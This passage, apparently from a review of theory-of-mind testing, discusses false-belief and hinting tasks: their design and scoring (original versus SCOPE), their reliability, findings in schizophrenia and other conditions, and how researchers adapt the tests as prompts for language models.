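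Research with deaf children points to the second explanation. Most deaf children have hearing parents, and many grow up with little fluent conversation in any language. In 1995 Peterson and Siegal reported that most of the deaf children they tested, aged eight to thirteen, failed a Sally-Anne task. Deaf children whose parents are deaf and sign with them from birth do about as well as hearing children, so deafness itself isn't the cause. In 2007 Schick and colleagues found that deaf children of hearing parents were also delayed on versions of the task that needed very little language, so trouble understanding the question can't easily explain the delay.

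Conversation might help children understand false beliefs by showing them that people disagree, or by teaching them sentences like "Maxi thinks the chocolate is in the cupboard", which can be true even when the chocolate is in the drawer. In 2003 Hale and Tager-Flusberg trained preschoolers who had failed false-belief tasks. Some practised sentences of this form with the verb "say", reporting false things a character had said. Their false-belief scores rose, while practice with a different kind of complex sentence didn't raise scores. Direct training on false-belief stories also raised scores, but without improving the children's grasp of the sentences. Learning this grammar therefore seems to be one way to pass the tasks, but not a necessary one.

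Children start to understand verbs such as "know" and "think" well before they pass the false-belief task. Zimmer and colleagues showed toddlers two characters, one who "knows" that an object is in one box and one who "thinks" it is in the other. At both 27 and 36 months, the toddlers at first looked more at the box chosen by the character who "knows". Their preference switched after the narrator asked where the object was, so the result is only suggestive.

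### Why children who pass can fail when the belief is true

Bloom and German thought that success on the task was informative. The true-belief failures described earlier challenge this.

In 2010 William Fabricius and colleagues argued that four- and five-year-olds don't yet understand belief and rely on the rule that whoever can't see the object will go to the wrong place. On this account, children don't work out what a person actually believes until they are six or older. If so, a four-year-old who passes the Maxi story has predicted Maxi's mistake without attributing a belief to him.

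Oktay-Gür and Rakoczy drew the opposite conclusion in 2017, that four-year-olds understand belief but are confused by a question with an obvious answer. Schidelko and Rakoczy list several findings that support this. Children had no difficulty when the true-belief task used no words, or when the experimenter warned them that she was about to ask "a baby question". According to *The Path to Fully Representational Theory of Mind*, children also did much better on true-belief stories when these came before the false-belief ones.

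The same article is also relevant to the experiments with a third, empty box. Another team found that children did well with three boxes, and suggested that a series of yes-or-no questions had confused the children in the earlier experiments.

Fabricius's account implies that children who get one animal right in the story of the cat and the cow will tend to get the other wrong. Schidelko and Rakoczy used two versions of this story and found that children who answered correctly about the cow were more likely to answer correctly about the cat. The correlations, controlling for age, were .54 in the first trial and .33 in the second.

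Fabricius responded in 2026 that older children could have produced the good results. In his reanalysis, seven-and-a-half-year-olds got 90 per cent right in the critical version, while four-and-a-half-year-olds got 55 per cent right, which is no better than chance. Rakoczy and Schidelko object that the dispute is about children who pass the initial false-belief story, but he included children who had failed it, most of them among the youngest.

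Their objection seems right, and the evidence now favours the view that many children who pass at four or five do understand belief. Rakoczy and Schidelko accept that children who understand belief may still sometimes use the simpler rule about seeing and knowing.

### What a pass and a fail show

In 2020 François Quesque and Yves Rossetti proposed two criteria for a task that tests theory of mind. The task must require the test-taker to represent someone's mental state, so that a simpler process can't produce the right answer. It must also require her to distinguish that person's mental state from her own. They argued that many popular tests don't meet these criteria, including some that ask people to name the emotion on a face.

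The false-belief task meets the requirement to keep two minds apart, because the child knows where the chocolate is and Maxi doesn't. A true-belief story on its own doesn't meet it, since the child and the character believe the same thing. Only some versions of the false-belief task also rule out simpler processes. The two-place story doesn't rule out Fabricius's rule, but the story of the cat and the cow does if the cat also goes away.

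A child who passes a well-controlled version can therefore work out what someone mistakenly believes, at least in a short story and when an adult asks. Passing doesn't show that she will think about other people's beliefs when nobody asks her to. It also doesn't show how she works them out. Hu and colleagues list several proposals: people may reason from a theory of how beliefs and desires lead to actions, imagine what they would do themselves, or link what they see directly to a mental state.

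A failure is harder to interpret, and researchers have to rule out explanations one at a time. Memory and reality questions identify children who lost track of the story. The photograph and screens tasks identify those who can't set aside what is currently true even when no beliefs are involved, and most three-year-olds are in this group. A child who passes all of these but fails the false-belief question probably has trouble with beliefs, or with being asked about them. She may still understand what other people want, see and intend.

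## How a hinting item is built, given and scored

In the hinting task, people explain in their own words what a speaker meant, and an examiner scores each explanation. The same ten answers can earn 20 points under one of the two scoring systems now in use and 10 under the other.

Corcoran, Mercer and Frith (1995) introduced the hinting task in *Schizophrenia, Symptomatology and Social Inference* to test Frith's proposal that certain symptoms of schizophrenia reflect a difficulty in appreciating other people's mental states. They found that some patients struggled with the task, depending on their symptoms.

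### The stories and the questions

The task consists of ten short stories about everyday encounters between two characters. Each story ends with one character dropping a hint. In an example from *What Do You Have in Mind?*, a review of such tests, Rebecca's birthday is approaching and she tells her father that she loves animals, especially dogs.

The procedure is the same for every story:

1. The examiner reads the story aloud and asks what the speaker really meant. A correct answer earns two points, and the examiner moves on to the next story.
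2. If the answer is wrong, the examiner reads out a more explicit hint and asks what the speaker wants the other character to do. A correct answer now earns one point.
3. If that answer is wrong too, the story earns nothing.

Totals run from 0 to 20.

The follow-up question, "What does Rebecca want her dad to do?", reveals that Rebecca wants something from her father, so the respondent only has to work out what it is. The opening question, "What does Rebecca really mean when she says this?", reveals only that the remark has more than its literal meaning. A one-point answer is therefore weaker evidence that someone can recognise a hint, and it differs from a two-point answer in the kind of evidence it provides as well as the amount.

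The total doesn't show this difference. Someone who needed the extra hint in all ten stories scores 10, and so does someone who understood five hints immediately and missed the other five completely. Some researchers who test language models drop the middle mark and score each answer as right or wrong.

The hinting task has no control questions to identify people who have lost track of a story, but the examiner can read the story again. *"Cool" and "Hot" Executive Functions*, a study of patients with schizophrenia that used the Spanish version, allowed as many readings as a person needed, so that poor memory or comprehension would interfere less. The score still doesn't show whether the person eventually followed the story.

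Guessing is less of a problem in the hinting task than in a false-belief story with two hiding places, because the hinting task has no list of answers to choose from.

### Patsy's suitcases under two sets of rules

In another story, Patsy is getting off a train with three heavy suitcases, and John is standing behind her. She says to him, "Gosh! These suitcases are a nuisance."

*Measuring mentalizing* (Klein, Springfield and colleagues, 2020) uses this story to compare the two scoring systems. The original rules give full marks to any answer to the effect that Patsy would like help with her suitcases. The stricter rules come from the Social Cognition Psychometric Evaluation (SCOPE) study, an American project to find the best tests of social understanding for use in schizophrenia trials. Its researchers reasoned that in every story the speaker is making a request of the other character, so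 a complete answer has to say what Patsy wants and that she wants it from John.

| Answer to the opening question | Original scoring | SCOPE scoring |
|---|---|---|
| "The suitcases are annoying her." | Not enough; the examiner gives the extra hint | Not enough; the examiner gives the extra hint |
| "She wants help with her suitcases." | 2 | 1 at most |
| "She wants John to help carry her suitcases." | 2 | 2 |

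Someone who gave answers like the middle one to all ten stories would score 20 under the original rules and no more than 10 under SCOPE scoring.

The answer has to mention John because anyone can see that a woman with three heavy suitcases could use some help, whether or not she says anything. A respondent who adds that she wants John to carry them has also recognised that her remark was a request aimed at him.

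But John is the only other person in the story, so a respondent who says "she wants help" may think it too obvious to mention who should help her. Grice expected cooperative speakers to give the right amount of information, which usually means leaving out what the listener already knows. Asking "Help from whom?" could show whether the respondent had John in mind, but the SCOPE procedure doesn't allow examiners to ask for more detail.

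The stricter rules were also meant to make scoring more consistent, and they list key words and phrases for examiners to listen for. This seems to have worked. *Comparing the Utility of Scoring Methods for the Hinting Task*, a master's thesis (McKemey, 2025), reports agreement between raters of .93 under the SCOPE rules and .82 under the original ones, where 1 is perfect agreement.

### The same answers marked twice

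The SCOPE examiners had written down the answers word for word, so Klein and colleagues could have them scored again. Three raters who had not been trained in the SCOPE rules scored them by the 1995 criteria. The main analysis covered 397 patients with schizophrenia or a related disorder and 300 controls without one. Most participants had taken the test twice, two to four weeks apart. Any difference between the columns below comes from the scoring, because the answers are the same.

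| | Original scoring | SCOPE scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, controls | 17.9 | 16.0 |
| Average score, patients | 15.6 | 13.6 |
| Controls with a perfect score | 20% | 5% |
| Patients with a perfect score | 8% | 1% |
| Internal consistency, controls | .53 | .55 |
| Internal consistency, patients | .69 | .63 |
| Test-retest reliability, controls | .58 | .55 |
| Test-retest reliability, patients | .71 | .60 |
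| Difference between patients and controls (Cohen's *d*) | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Correlation with functional capacity, patients | .28 | .38 |

The clearest benefit of SCOPE scoring is fewer perfect scores. This matters in a treatment trial, because patients who start near the maximum have little room to improve. In one earlier trial that Klein and colleagues cite, 57 per cent of participants scored at least 17 before treatment. In their own data, SCOPE's strict marking cut the number of patients scoring 17 or more from 189 to 90, and the number of controls from 235 to 135. Almost half the controls still scored within three points of the maximum.

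Strict marking did not separate patients from controls any better. Both groups lost about two points, so there was little change in Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups. At a *d* of 0.77, the average control scores higher than roughly three-quarters of the patients, so the groups overlap a good deal.

Klein and colleagues expected SCOPE scoring to make the test more reliable too, but the patients' test-retest reliability fell from .71 to .60, the study's minimum. The controls' reliability was below that minimum under both systems. So at least some of the extra spread in the patients' scores was probably noise. Some of that noise may have come from wording. A patient who says "she wants help" at one visit and "she wants him to help" at the next may have understood Patsy equally well both times, but the two answers get different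 scores only under SCOPE scoring.

Internal consistency was below the recommended .80 for both groups under both systems. The measure here is Cronbach's alpha, which depends on the number of items, *k*, and on how strongly they correlate with one another on average, *r*. If the items all have about the same spread, then:

α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

For ten stories, the controls' alpha of .55 implies an average correlation between stories of about .11, so a healthy adult's score on one story predicts very little about her score on another. Adding stories would make the test more reliable, because random slips tend to cancel out. By the same formula, the test would need about 33 stories of the same quality to reach .80 for controls, and about 24 for patients.

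The last row of the table concerns functional capacity, which the researchers measured by having patients do everyday tasks that involve handling money and communicating. The correlation with hinting scores was significantly higher under SCOPE scoring. But when Klein and colleagues took memory, processing speed and other general abilities into account, the correlations were .29 and .34, and the difference was no longer significant. They suggest that a complete answer may require some of the same problem-solving as the everyday tasks.

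Relatives, friends and clinicians had also rated how well many of the patients managed in daily life. After the same adjustment, these ratings correlated at .21 with SCOPE scores and not at all with the original scores (−.02). Klein and colleagues take this to suggest that strict marking captures something about social understanding that general ability doesn't explain. They recommend SCOPE scoring even though it is less reliable.

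### The cost of short answers

McKemey tested whether SCOPE scoring penalises people for saying little. The participants were 173 patients in a day programme at a US psychiatric hospital. Most had depression, and only three had been diagnosed with a psychotic disorder. An examiner marked their answers by the SCOPE rules, and independent raters later marked recordings of the same answers by the original rules. McKemey also counted the words in each person's answers to the opening questions.

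As in the schizophrenia samples, strict marking lowered both the average score, here from 16.9 to 15.4, and the share of perfect scores, from 13 to 1 per cent. People who used fewer words than average lost the equivalent of about 1.9 points, while those who used more lost about 1.1. The SCOPE score therefore partly reflects how much a person says, though brevity can't explain the whole drop, since talkative people lost points too.

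McKemey found that hinting scores were weakly related to scores on another test of theory of mind, in which people read mental states from photographs of eyes. The relationship was about the same under both scoring systems, but it should have been stronger under the stricter rules if they measured theory of mind better.

This offers another way to interpret Klein and colleagues' results. Some people with schizophrenia speak very little, which is a symptom of the illness. A marking system that penalises short answers might predict how patients cope in daily life partly because it detects this symptom. McKemey recommends accounting for the number of words when using SCOPE scoring. That seems sensible, but it could also remove some real differences in understanding if the patients who speak least also understand hints least well.

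### Why SCOPE recommended the task

The SCOPE researchers tested the hinting task in two large studies, using the strict rules in both. Pinkham, Penn and colleagues (2016), in *Social Cognition Psychometric Evaluation*, compared eight tests in 179 outpatients with schizophrenia and 104 controls. The hinting task and a test of recognising emotions in videos performed best. Pinkham, Harvey and Penn (2017) repeated the comparison with 218 patients, 154 controls and a partly new set of tests, and again recommended the hinting task for clinical trials.

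The hinting task took about seven minutes, patients found it fairly pleasant, and few people scored at the very top or bottom. Patients' scores were reasonably stable over two to four weeks, with a test-retest correlation of .70. The scores also helped predict patients' everyday skills and their performance in role-played conversations, even after the researchers controlled for general cognitive ability and the other social tests.

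In making this recommendation, Pinkham and colleagues gave low priority to internal consistency and to differences between patients and controls, because these matter less in a trial that follows patients over time. Both results were modest. Internal consistency was .68 for patients and .64 for controls, and patients averaged 13.4 points while controls averaged 15.4. The gap was more than three points in the initial study, according to figures in *Validation of the Brazilian version of the Hinting Task*, so its size depends a good deal on who takes part.

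The hinting task can also work well for patients but poorly for other people. In *Social cognition psychometric evaluation (SCOPE) in people with early psychosis*, Ludwig, Pinkham and colleagues (2017) gave the original eight tests to 38 people in the first five years of a psychotic illness and 39 controls. The hinting task was the only test they judged acceptable without changes. Its test-retest reliability was .74 for the patients but only .20 for the controls. The controls averaged 17.7 out of 20, so the clustering of their scores near the maximum may explain much of the low reliability.

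Klein and colleagues marked this group's answers by both sets of rules, and the stricter SCOPE rules separated patients from controls better. On the second visit, only the SCOPE scores differed significantly between the two groups. But even under the SCOPE rules, 19 of the patients and 30 of the controls scored 17 or more on their first attempt.

In *Reliability of Theory of Mind Tasks in Schizophrenia, ASD, and Nonclinical Populations*, Tsui, Wong and colleagues (2024) pooled the published results and also found the hinting task more reliable in people with schizophrenia than in people without a psychiatric diagnosis. Average internal consistency was .71 in the first group and .55 in the second, and test-retest reliability was .65 and .53. Both differences were statistically significant. The test may suit students especially poorly. In *Measuring social cognition within the university*,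 Klein, Springfield and Pinkham (2024) gave it to 265 undergraduates and found a pronounced ceiling effect. McKemey puts the share of perfect scores at 22 per cent.

The SCOPE figures for the hinting task's internal consistency fall below .80, the usual standard for calling it good. *European Psychiatric Association guidance on assessment of cognitive impairment in schizophrenia* still lists good internal consistency among the task's strengths, although it mentions weaker results from an Asian sample.

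Even for patients, the task is better at comparing groups than at assessing one person. The typical error in an individual's score is the standard deviation of scores multiplied by the square root of one minus the test's reliability. For Klein and colleagues' patients under SCOPE scoring, that is 3.4 × √(1 − 0.60), or about 2.2 points, which is nearly as large as the average difference of 2.4 points between patients and controls. A single low score could therefore easily be due to chance.

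### Translations and new stories

Researchers have translated the task into many languages, including Dutch, Korean, Japanese and Brazilian Portuguese. A translator has to adapt the hints and decide which answers count as correct. The Spanish version comes with a list of accepted answers for each story.

Gil, Fernández-Modamio and colleagues (2012) compared patients with schizophrenia and controls in *Adaptation of the Hinting Task theory of the mind test to Spanish*. Raters agreed well, and scores were stable when people retook the test. The patients scored significantly lower on eight of the ten stories, so the other two contributed little to separating the groups.

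The full set of ten stories had rather low internal consistency, so Gil and colleagues drew on an earlier study to make a five-story version, which had good internal consistency. Shortening a test normally lowers its alpha, so the five remaining stories must have correlated with one another much better than the full set did. Some of the low internal consistency may therefore come from particular stories rather than from the idea of testing people with hints.

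*Is Schizophrenia a Scapegoat?*, a study of patients in Turkey, changed the test more drastically by using only two of the ten stories, so totals could range only from 0 to 4. Scores from different versions aren't directly comparable, even when researchers report them all as hinting-task results.

New stories are also useful when people take the test more than once. In Klein and colleagues' data, both groups scored about half a point higher on their second visit, with no treatment in between, perhaps because they remembered the stories. Other researchers have written ten more stories, and *Working memory and processing speed training in schizophrenia*, the plan for a clinical trial, uses both sets. Each participant hears five stories from each set before the training and the remaining ten afterwards.

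### No stories without a hint

All ten stories end in a hint. The task has no stories that end in a purely literal remark, which would be comparable to the true-belief control in false-belief research.

After a few stories, a respondent may notice that the speaker always wants something from the other character. She can then ask herself what a person in that situation would want, without thinking about why the speaker chose those words. This would work well for Patsy's story. Even without hearing her remark, many people would probably say that a woman with three heavy suitcases wants the man behind her to carry them. Rebecca's story is harder to solve this way, because without her remark there would be no reason to think of a dog.

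Tsui and colleagues judged that the hinting task meets both of Quesque and Rossetti's criteria, including the one that rules out simpler processes. The suitcase story makes that doubtful, and without control stories researchers can't tell how often people succeed by using a simpler process.

A control story would be easy to write. Patsy could make the same remark to John on the phone that evening, after she has unpacked at home. The right answer would be that she is complaining about her journey. Someone who always looks for a request, or who tends to read too much into what people say, would get this wrong, though they can get full marks on the present test.

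The question would also need to change. "What does Patsy really mean?" could mislead adults by suggesting that an ordinary complaint has a hidden meaning, much as the obvious question in a true-belief story seems to mislead children. A neutral question, such as "Why does Patsy say this?", would work for both kinds of story.

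## What the hinting task measures in people

Some people with schizophrenia hear voices or believe that strangers are plotting against them. Others withdraw, say little and show hardly any emotion, and still others speak incoherently. Psychiatrists call hallucinations and delusions positive symptoms, because they add something to ordinary experience, and call withdrawal and flat emotion negative symptoms. In 1992 the psychologist Chris Frith proposed that many of these symptoms come from a difficulty in representing mental states, including those of other people.

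### Do scores follow symptoms?

In Frith's theory, as *Mentalizing in schizophrenia is more than just solving theory of mind tasks* summarises it, patients with negative symptoms tend to miss other people's intentions altogether, while patients with paranoid symptoms see intentions that aren't there or find a message in something incidental. When Patsy complains to John about her suitcases, a withdrawn patient might say that suitcases are heavy, while a suspicious patient might say that she is accusing John of something.

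If Frith was right, hinting scores should depend more on a patient's current symptoms than on the diagnosis. Patients in remission, whose symptoms have subsided, should do about as well as anyone else. Consistent with this prediction, Corcoran and colleagues reported in 1995 that patients with paranoid symptoms scored lower than patients in remission.

Later researchers mostly agree that symptoms matter but disagree about which ones. In 2001 Pickup and Frith gave patients false-belief tasks and found the clearest difficulty in those with behavioural signs such as withdrawal or incoherent speech, and only weak evidence of it in those with paranoid symptoms. In *Symptomatology and social inference* (2005), Marjoram, Gardner and colleagues gave the hinting task to 15 patients with schizophrenia, 15 with a mood disorder and 15 healthy people. The schizophrenia group scored lowest, but people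 with severe delusions and hallucinations did badly whatever their diagnosis, as Frith would have expected.

*Positive symptoms of schizophrenia and their relationship with cognitive and emotional executive functions* reports almost the reverse. Hinting scores had almost no correlation with delusions (.01) or hallucinations (.05), but they were lower in patients with more severe formal thought disorder (−.46), which makes speech disorganised. The link with thought disorder could be due to chance. The researchers correlated four symptoms with 15 test scores, and six of those 60 correlations reached the usual threshold for significance, where about three would be expected to by chance alone.

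In 2007 Sprong and colleagues pooled studies that used various tests of theory of mind. Patients with disorganised symptoms scored 2.23 standard deviations below controls, those with negative symptoms 1.28, those with paranoid symptoms 1.24 and those in remission 0.69. The severity of the problem therefore varies with symptoms. However, patients whose speech is incoherent may also have trouble giving an answer that an examiner can mark, so the format of the tests may explain part of the disorganised group's low score.

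The gap of 0.69 for patients in remission is a problem for Frith's prediction. People at ultra-high risk of psychosis, who have not yet had a full psychotic episode, also do worse than controls. *Social Cognition in Individuals at Ultra-High Risk for Psychosis*, a meta-analysis, found a gap of 0.52 on verbal tests, which included hinting and false-belief tasks.

One interpretation is that mild difficulty understanding other minds is a lasting trait, present before the illness and after it. But people at high risk often already have mild symptoms, and patients in remission may still have some. These studies also compare different people at different stages. To tell a trait from a passing state, researchers would have to test the same patients when ill and when well.

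The study that summarises Frith's theory also tested more directly his idea that patients misread people in two ways. Twenty-one young men in Montreal with active paranoid schizophrenia and 29 controls heard twenty hinting stories, the original ten and ten more by Marjoram and colleagues. The patients averaged 15.4 on the original stories and the controls 18.5. Two judges then sorted the wrong answers to the opening questions. If Frith is right, paranoid patients should be especially likely to attribute the wrong intention, but they made much the same kinds of mistakes as the controls. Wrong intentions accounted for 35 per cent of the patients' errors and 33 per cent of the controls' errors.

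The patients did show suspicion on another test. In one of its stories, a woman threatens to drown some kittens if nobody buys them. Nine of the 21 patients thought she really intended to do it, and none of the controls did. The researchers chose this story for closer analysis because it invited a paranoid answer. The hinting task may be bad at detecting such answers, since each of its stories contains a genuine request for the respondent to find.

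### Other diagnoses

Klein and colleagues note that researchers have also used the hinting task with autistic people and people with bipolar disorder or Parkinson's disease. Some of the most relevant evidence about autism and bipolar disorder comes from related tests.

*Theory of Mind Deficits in Bipolar Disorder in Remission* (Chauhan, 2022) compared 40 patients with 40 controls on a test of faux pas, remarks that hurt someone without the speaker meaning to. In a typical story, the winner of a writing contest tells someone that winning was easy because the other entries were terrible, not knowing that the listener had also entered. The patients did worse than the controls on these stories but equally well on control stories, so general trouble following a story can't explain the difference. The result doesn't necessarily carry over to hints, because recognising a faux pas means working out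 what the speaker didn't know.

Autistic children often fail the Sally-Anne test, but some studies have found that they understand indirect requests. *Individual Differences in Mentalizing Capacity Predict Indirect Request Comprehension* (Trott and Bergen, 2018) cites two. In one, autistic children had trouble with irony but understood indirect requests, including those with no conventional form. In the other, they sometimes complied with indirect requests more reliably than other children did. These were different children from those in the Sally-Anne experiment, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a person can understand such hints without being good at reasoning about false beliefs.

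Tests of theory of mind don't necessarily distinguish one condition from another. *Social Cognition in Schizophrenia and Autism Spectrum Disorders*, a meta-analysis, pooled eight studies that gave the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test to people with schizophrenia and people with autism. In this test, people choose a word for the mental state in a photograph of someone's eyes. The two groups' scores did not differ significantly, although the results varied a lot from study to study.

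### What else goes with a high score

If the hinting task measures theory of mind, people who do well on it should also do well on other tests of theory of mind. Among 73 outpatients in Dublin with schizophrenia or a closely related disorder, hinting scores correlated at .39 with scores on the Eyes test, so differences in one score account for only about 15 per cent of the differences in the other. Hinting scores did not correlate with IQ, but they did correlate with working memory and verbal memory, which is unsurprising because the test consists of listening to stories.

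In the Montreal study, scores on four of the five tests, including the hinting task, all correlated with one another, and each pair shared about 10 to 31 per cent of their variance. Scores on the fifth, the Eyes test, did not correlate significantly with the others. A single underlying ability could explain the correlations among the four, though the sample was too small to rule out several abilities. Unlike in Dublin, hinting scores also correlated with IQ and years of schooling.

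The two studies also differ on which test separates patients from controls. In Dublin the patients scored significantly lower only on the Eyes test. In Montreal the hinting task separated the groups best, even after the researchers allowed for IQ and schooling, and the Eyes test didn't separate them at all. That may be because the Montreal controls averaged 21.7 out of 36 on the Eyes test, while controls elsewhere usually average between 25 and 28. The hinting result is harder to explain, but the Montreal patients all had active paranoid symptoms, so their difficulties may have been more severe.

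There is less evidence on whether the same people do well on both hinting and false-belief tasks. In 2011, Kosmidis and colleagues gave seven tests, including these two, to 28 patients with schizophrenia and 30 controls. The patients did worse on both, but this is weak evidence of a shared ability, because people with schizophrenia do worse on many tests that have nothing to do with other minds. Stronger evidence would be that patients who failed one test also tended to fail the other, but scores on the seven tests were not all correlated within the patient group.

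In the early-psychosis sample that Klein and colleagues rescored, people with higher hinting scores did somewhat better on everyday tasks and in role-played conversations, but these relationships were no longer significant once the researchers accounted for general cognitive ability. The sample was small, so the analysis could have missed a modest relationship.

### Convention or the speaker's mind?

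Some indirect requests have a conventional form. "Can you turn on the heater?" is literally a question about ability, but English speakers hear it as a request. "It's cold in here" has no such form, and neither does Patsy's remark about her suitcases, so respondents can't recognise her remark as a request from its wording alone.

People taking the hinting task may recognise the situation from habit, since someone who complains about heavy luggage usually wants help with it. On this view, the task measures familiarity with social habits more than theory of mind.

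Research on young children provides some support. In the doctoral dissertation *Pragmatic Enrichment in Language Processing and Development*, Lewis reports that even three-year-olds are good at understanding indirect requests, and argues that children are limited by their inexperience in conversation and their lack of knowledge about the world. Since most three-year-olds fail the false-belief task, understanding an indirect request can't generally depend on whatever that task requires. But it could still depend on understanding what the speaker wants, which children can do earlier.

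Trott and Bergen devised a more direct test, borrowing from the false-belief task. Their participants read short stories written in the second person. In one story, you are on a winter road trip with your friend Jonathan. At a petrol station, you see a warning light showing that the car's heater is broken. In one version Jonathan sees it too, and in the other he is inside buying snacks. When you drive off, he shivers and says, "Man, it's really cold in here."

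In both versions, Jonathan makes the same remark and you know the heater is broken. The only difference is whether he knows. He is probably asking you to turn the heater on if he doesn't know it's broken, and probably just complaining if he does. Someone who relies on a habit like "people who mention the cold want the heater on" should give the same answer to both versions.

In the first two experiments, participants chose between two paraphrases of the remark, one a request and one a complaint. In the third, they said whether the speaker was making a request.

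| Experiment | Participants analysed | Heard a request when the speaker didn't know of the obstacle | Heard a request when the speaker knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: choice of paraphrase | 42 | 76% | 30% |
| 2: choice of paraphrase | 78 | 71% | 29% |
| 3: yes-or-no question | 82 | 57% | 42% |

The smaller difference in the third experiment is probably the better guide. In the other two, the complaint was worded something like "it's too bad the heater is broken", so a participant could choose correctly by remembering what Jonathan knew, without considering what he meant. The yes-or-no question removed this clue, and the difference shrank from more than 40 percentage points to 15. Some participants may also have thought Jonathan was asking for something else, such as a blanket.

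Participants might have interpreted a remark as a request whenever the speaker knew less than they did. To test this, Trott and Bergen ran another experiment in which everyone knew about the obstacle, but the speaker knew of a way around it in only one version. This time participants interpreted the remark as a request more often when the speaker knew of a way around the obstacle (68 per cent against 31 per cent), so they were evidently considering what the speaker knew and not just noticing that the speaker knew less.

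Habit alone can't explain these results. Similar evidence comes from the word "some". If a woman has checked all her investments and says that some lost money, we infer that not all of them did. We can't infer this if she has checked only a few. Bergen and Grodner (2012), in *Speaker Knowledge Influences The Comprehension Of Pragmatic Inferences*, found that readers take account of what the speaker knows as they read the sentence.

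Not everyone uses what a speaker knows to interpret a request. In Trott and Bergen's first experiment, 19 per cent of participants either ignored the speaker's knowledge or were swayed by it in the wrong direction, and only 17 per cent followed it in every story. To find out why people differed, the researchers had participants in the second and third experiments read a Hemingway story about a couple breaking up and answer questions about what the characters think and feel. Those who answered better were more influenced by the speaker's knowledge, even after the researchers accounted for how well they had understood the plot.

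This correlation is less impressive than it seems, because the Hemingway test partly measures the same skill. One of its questions, which is very close to a hinting item, asks what a character means when he says "It isn't fun anymore". Participants earn two points for answering that he is tired of the relationship, and none for answering that he isn't enjoying the fishing.

The link also depended on the task. In a follow-up, *When Do Comprehenders Mentalize for Pragmatic Inference?*, Trott and Bergen (2020) found that people's mentalizing scores predicted their performance when they had to report what the speaker knew or when the story stated it. The correlation was weak or absent when they had to infer the speaker's knowledge from events and then interpret the remark. In the hinting task, respondents mostly have to infer such things themselves.

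So many adults use a speaker's knowledge to interpret a hint, at least when they have plenty of time to read. But the hinting task doesn't require this, because none of its stories comes in two versions that differ only in what the speaker knows. A respondent who would have ignored Jonathan's knowledge could still get full marks.

### How the demands of the two tests differ

| | False-belief task | Hinting task |
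|---|---|---|
| Mental state in question | What a character believes | What a speaker wants the listener to do |
| Main difficulty | Setting aside a fact that the test-taker knows | Supplying a request that the story leaves unstated |
| Form of the answer | Usually one place or object, right or wrong | A free explanation, which an examiner marks |
| A way to pass without considering the character's mind | Name the place where the object isn't | Say what anyone in that situation would want |
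| Check on that shortcut | A true-belief story or a third hiding place | None in the standard ten stories |

The main difficulties of the two tasks are nearly opposite. In the Maxi story, knowing where the chocolate is makes the task harder for a child. On the hinting task, someone who knows a lot about railway platforms, birthdays and tired colleagues can more easily work out what a remark is for.

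Hinting scores also depend on how people express their answers. A patient who understands Patsy's hint still has to put her request into words, so brief or disorganised speech can lower the score. Such speech has little effect on a test that a person can pass by pointing, as when a child shows that they understand Maxi's mistake by pointing at the cupboard.

A person could therefore pass either test and fail the other without having any general problem with theory of mind. In the story of the broken heater, understanding Jonathan when he hasn't seen the warning light requires the reader both to set aside the fact that the heater is broken and to infer his unstated request. The standard versions of the two tests never require both in the same answer.

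## Turning the two tests into prompts

Psychologists designed both tests for an examiner and a respondent in the same room. To give the tests to a language model, a researcher has to decide how to present the stories, what form the answers should take, how many times to ask and whom to compare the model with. Each decision can raise or lower the score.

### From a spoken story to a written one

A person taking the hinting task hears the stories read aloud. A model gets them as text and can refer to every word while answering, so it avoids the memory demands that may lower some patients' scores. It also gets no cues from the examiner's voice, which could make Patsy sound weary or pleading.

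Researchers often leave out the second, more explicit hint too. Strachan and colleagues dropped it and marked each answer right or wrong. As they note, this is harsher than the usual procedure, because a respondent who would have earned one point after the extra hint gets none. The score also no longer distinguishes a model that needs the extra hint from one that would fail even with it.

Other researchers make the opening question easier. *ToMBench* (2024), a large collection of theory of mind items for language models, illustrates its hinting test with a question about what one character hopes the other will do. This is close to the follow-up question in the original task, which gives away that the speaker wants something. Brunet-Gouet, Vidal and Roux (2023), in *Can a conversational agent pass theory-of-mind tasks?*, tried two such changes on the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT. Its scores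 improved when they asked directly about the character's intentions, but not when they added cues that the speaker was trying to communicate something. Two hinting scores may therefore differ only because the researchers worded the question differently.

False-belief stories change in another way. Children often watch dolls act out the story, and they choose what to pay attention to. Hu and colleagues point out that in a written story every detail seems to be there for a reason. In their example, a woman finds a transparent bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Anyone watching would take for granted that she can't taste the popcorn through the plastic. If the text states that she can't, a reader may conclude that she has to rely on the label, and wrongly answer that she expects chocolate.

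### The form of the answer

Free-text answers are closest to the original hinting task, but somebody has to mark them. Strachan and colleagues divided this work among five people. One person marked all the sessions of a given test, and a second marked 20 per cent of them as a check. The markers agreed on over 95 per cent of the answers marked twice and settled the rest as a group.

Chat models often list several interpretations without choosing one. *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models* (Holl-Etten, Schnaderbeck and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in its pilot of three story tests related to the hinting task. The final prompt told the models to give the single most likely answer, be brief and imagine themselves in the characters' position.

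Strachan and colleagues gave no such instruction, and their faux pas test shows how much this can matter. When they asked whether a speaker had known the fact that made a remark hurtful, GPT-4 often replied that the story didn't give enough information, which counted as wrong. When they asked whether it was *more likely* that the speaker knew or didn't know, all its answers were right. Its low score on the original question came largely from not committing to an answer.

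Sentence completion avoids this problem and suits false-belief stories, where the answer is usually one word. *LLMs Can Get Inside Your Head*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives an example from research by the psychologist Michal Kosinski. After a story about a bottle of beer marked "wine", the model must complete the sentence "The person believes that the bottle is full of". Even a model that has only been pre-trained can continue a sentence like this. But the format leaves no room for intermediate steps, which are a reasoning model's main advantage.

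A researcher can also compare the probabilities that the model gives to two words instead of having it write an answer. Suppose a model gives "basket" a probability of 0.30 and "box" 0.10 after "Sally will look for the marble in the". It favours the right answer by three to one, which is more informative than a one-word answer. However, some words are likely whatever the characters believe. In an example from Hu and colleagues, Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model may predict that Anne will look in the kitchen because forks are usually there. A true-belief control, in which Sally watches the marble move, can help detect this. If "basket" still leads by three to one, her belief has made no difference to the prediction.

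Multiple choice is the easiest format to mark, but it changes the hinting task the most. That task is difficult mainly because the respondent must infer a request that nobody has stated, and a list of options states it. With four options, a guesser also has a 25 per cent chance of being right. Hu and colleagues add that the wording can reveal the answer, for example if the correct option shares more words with the question than the wrong ones do.

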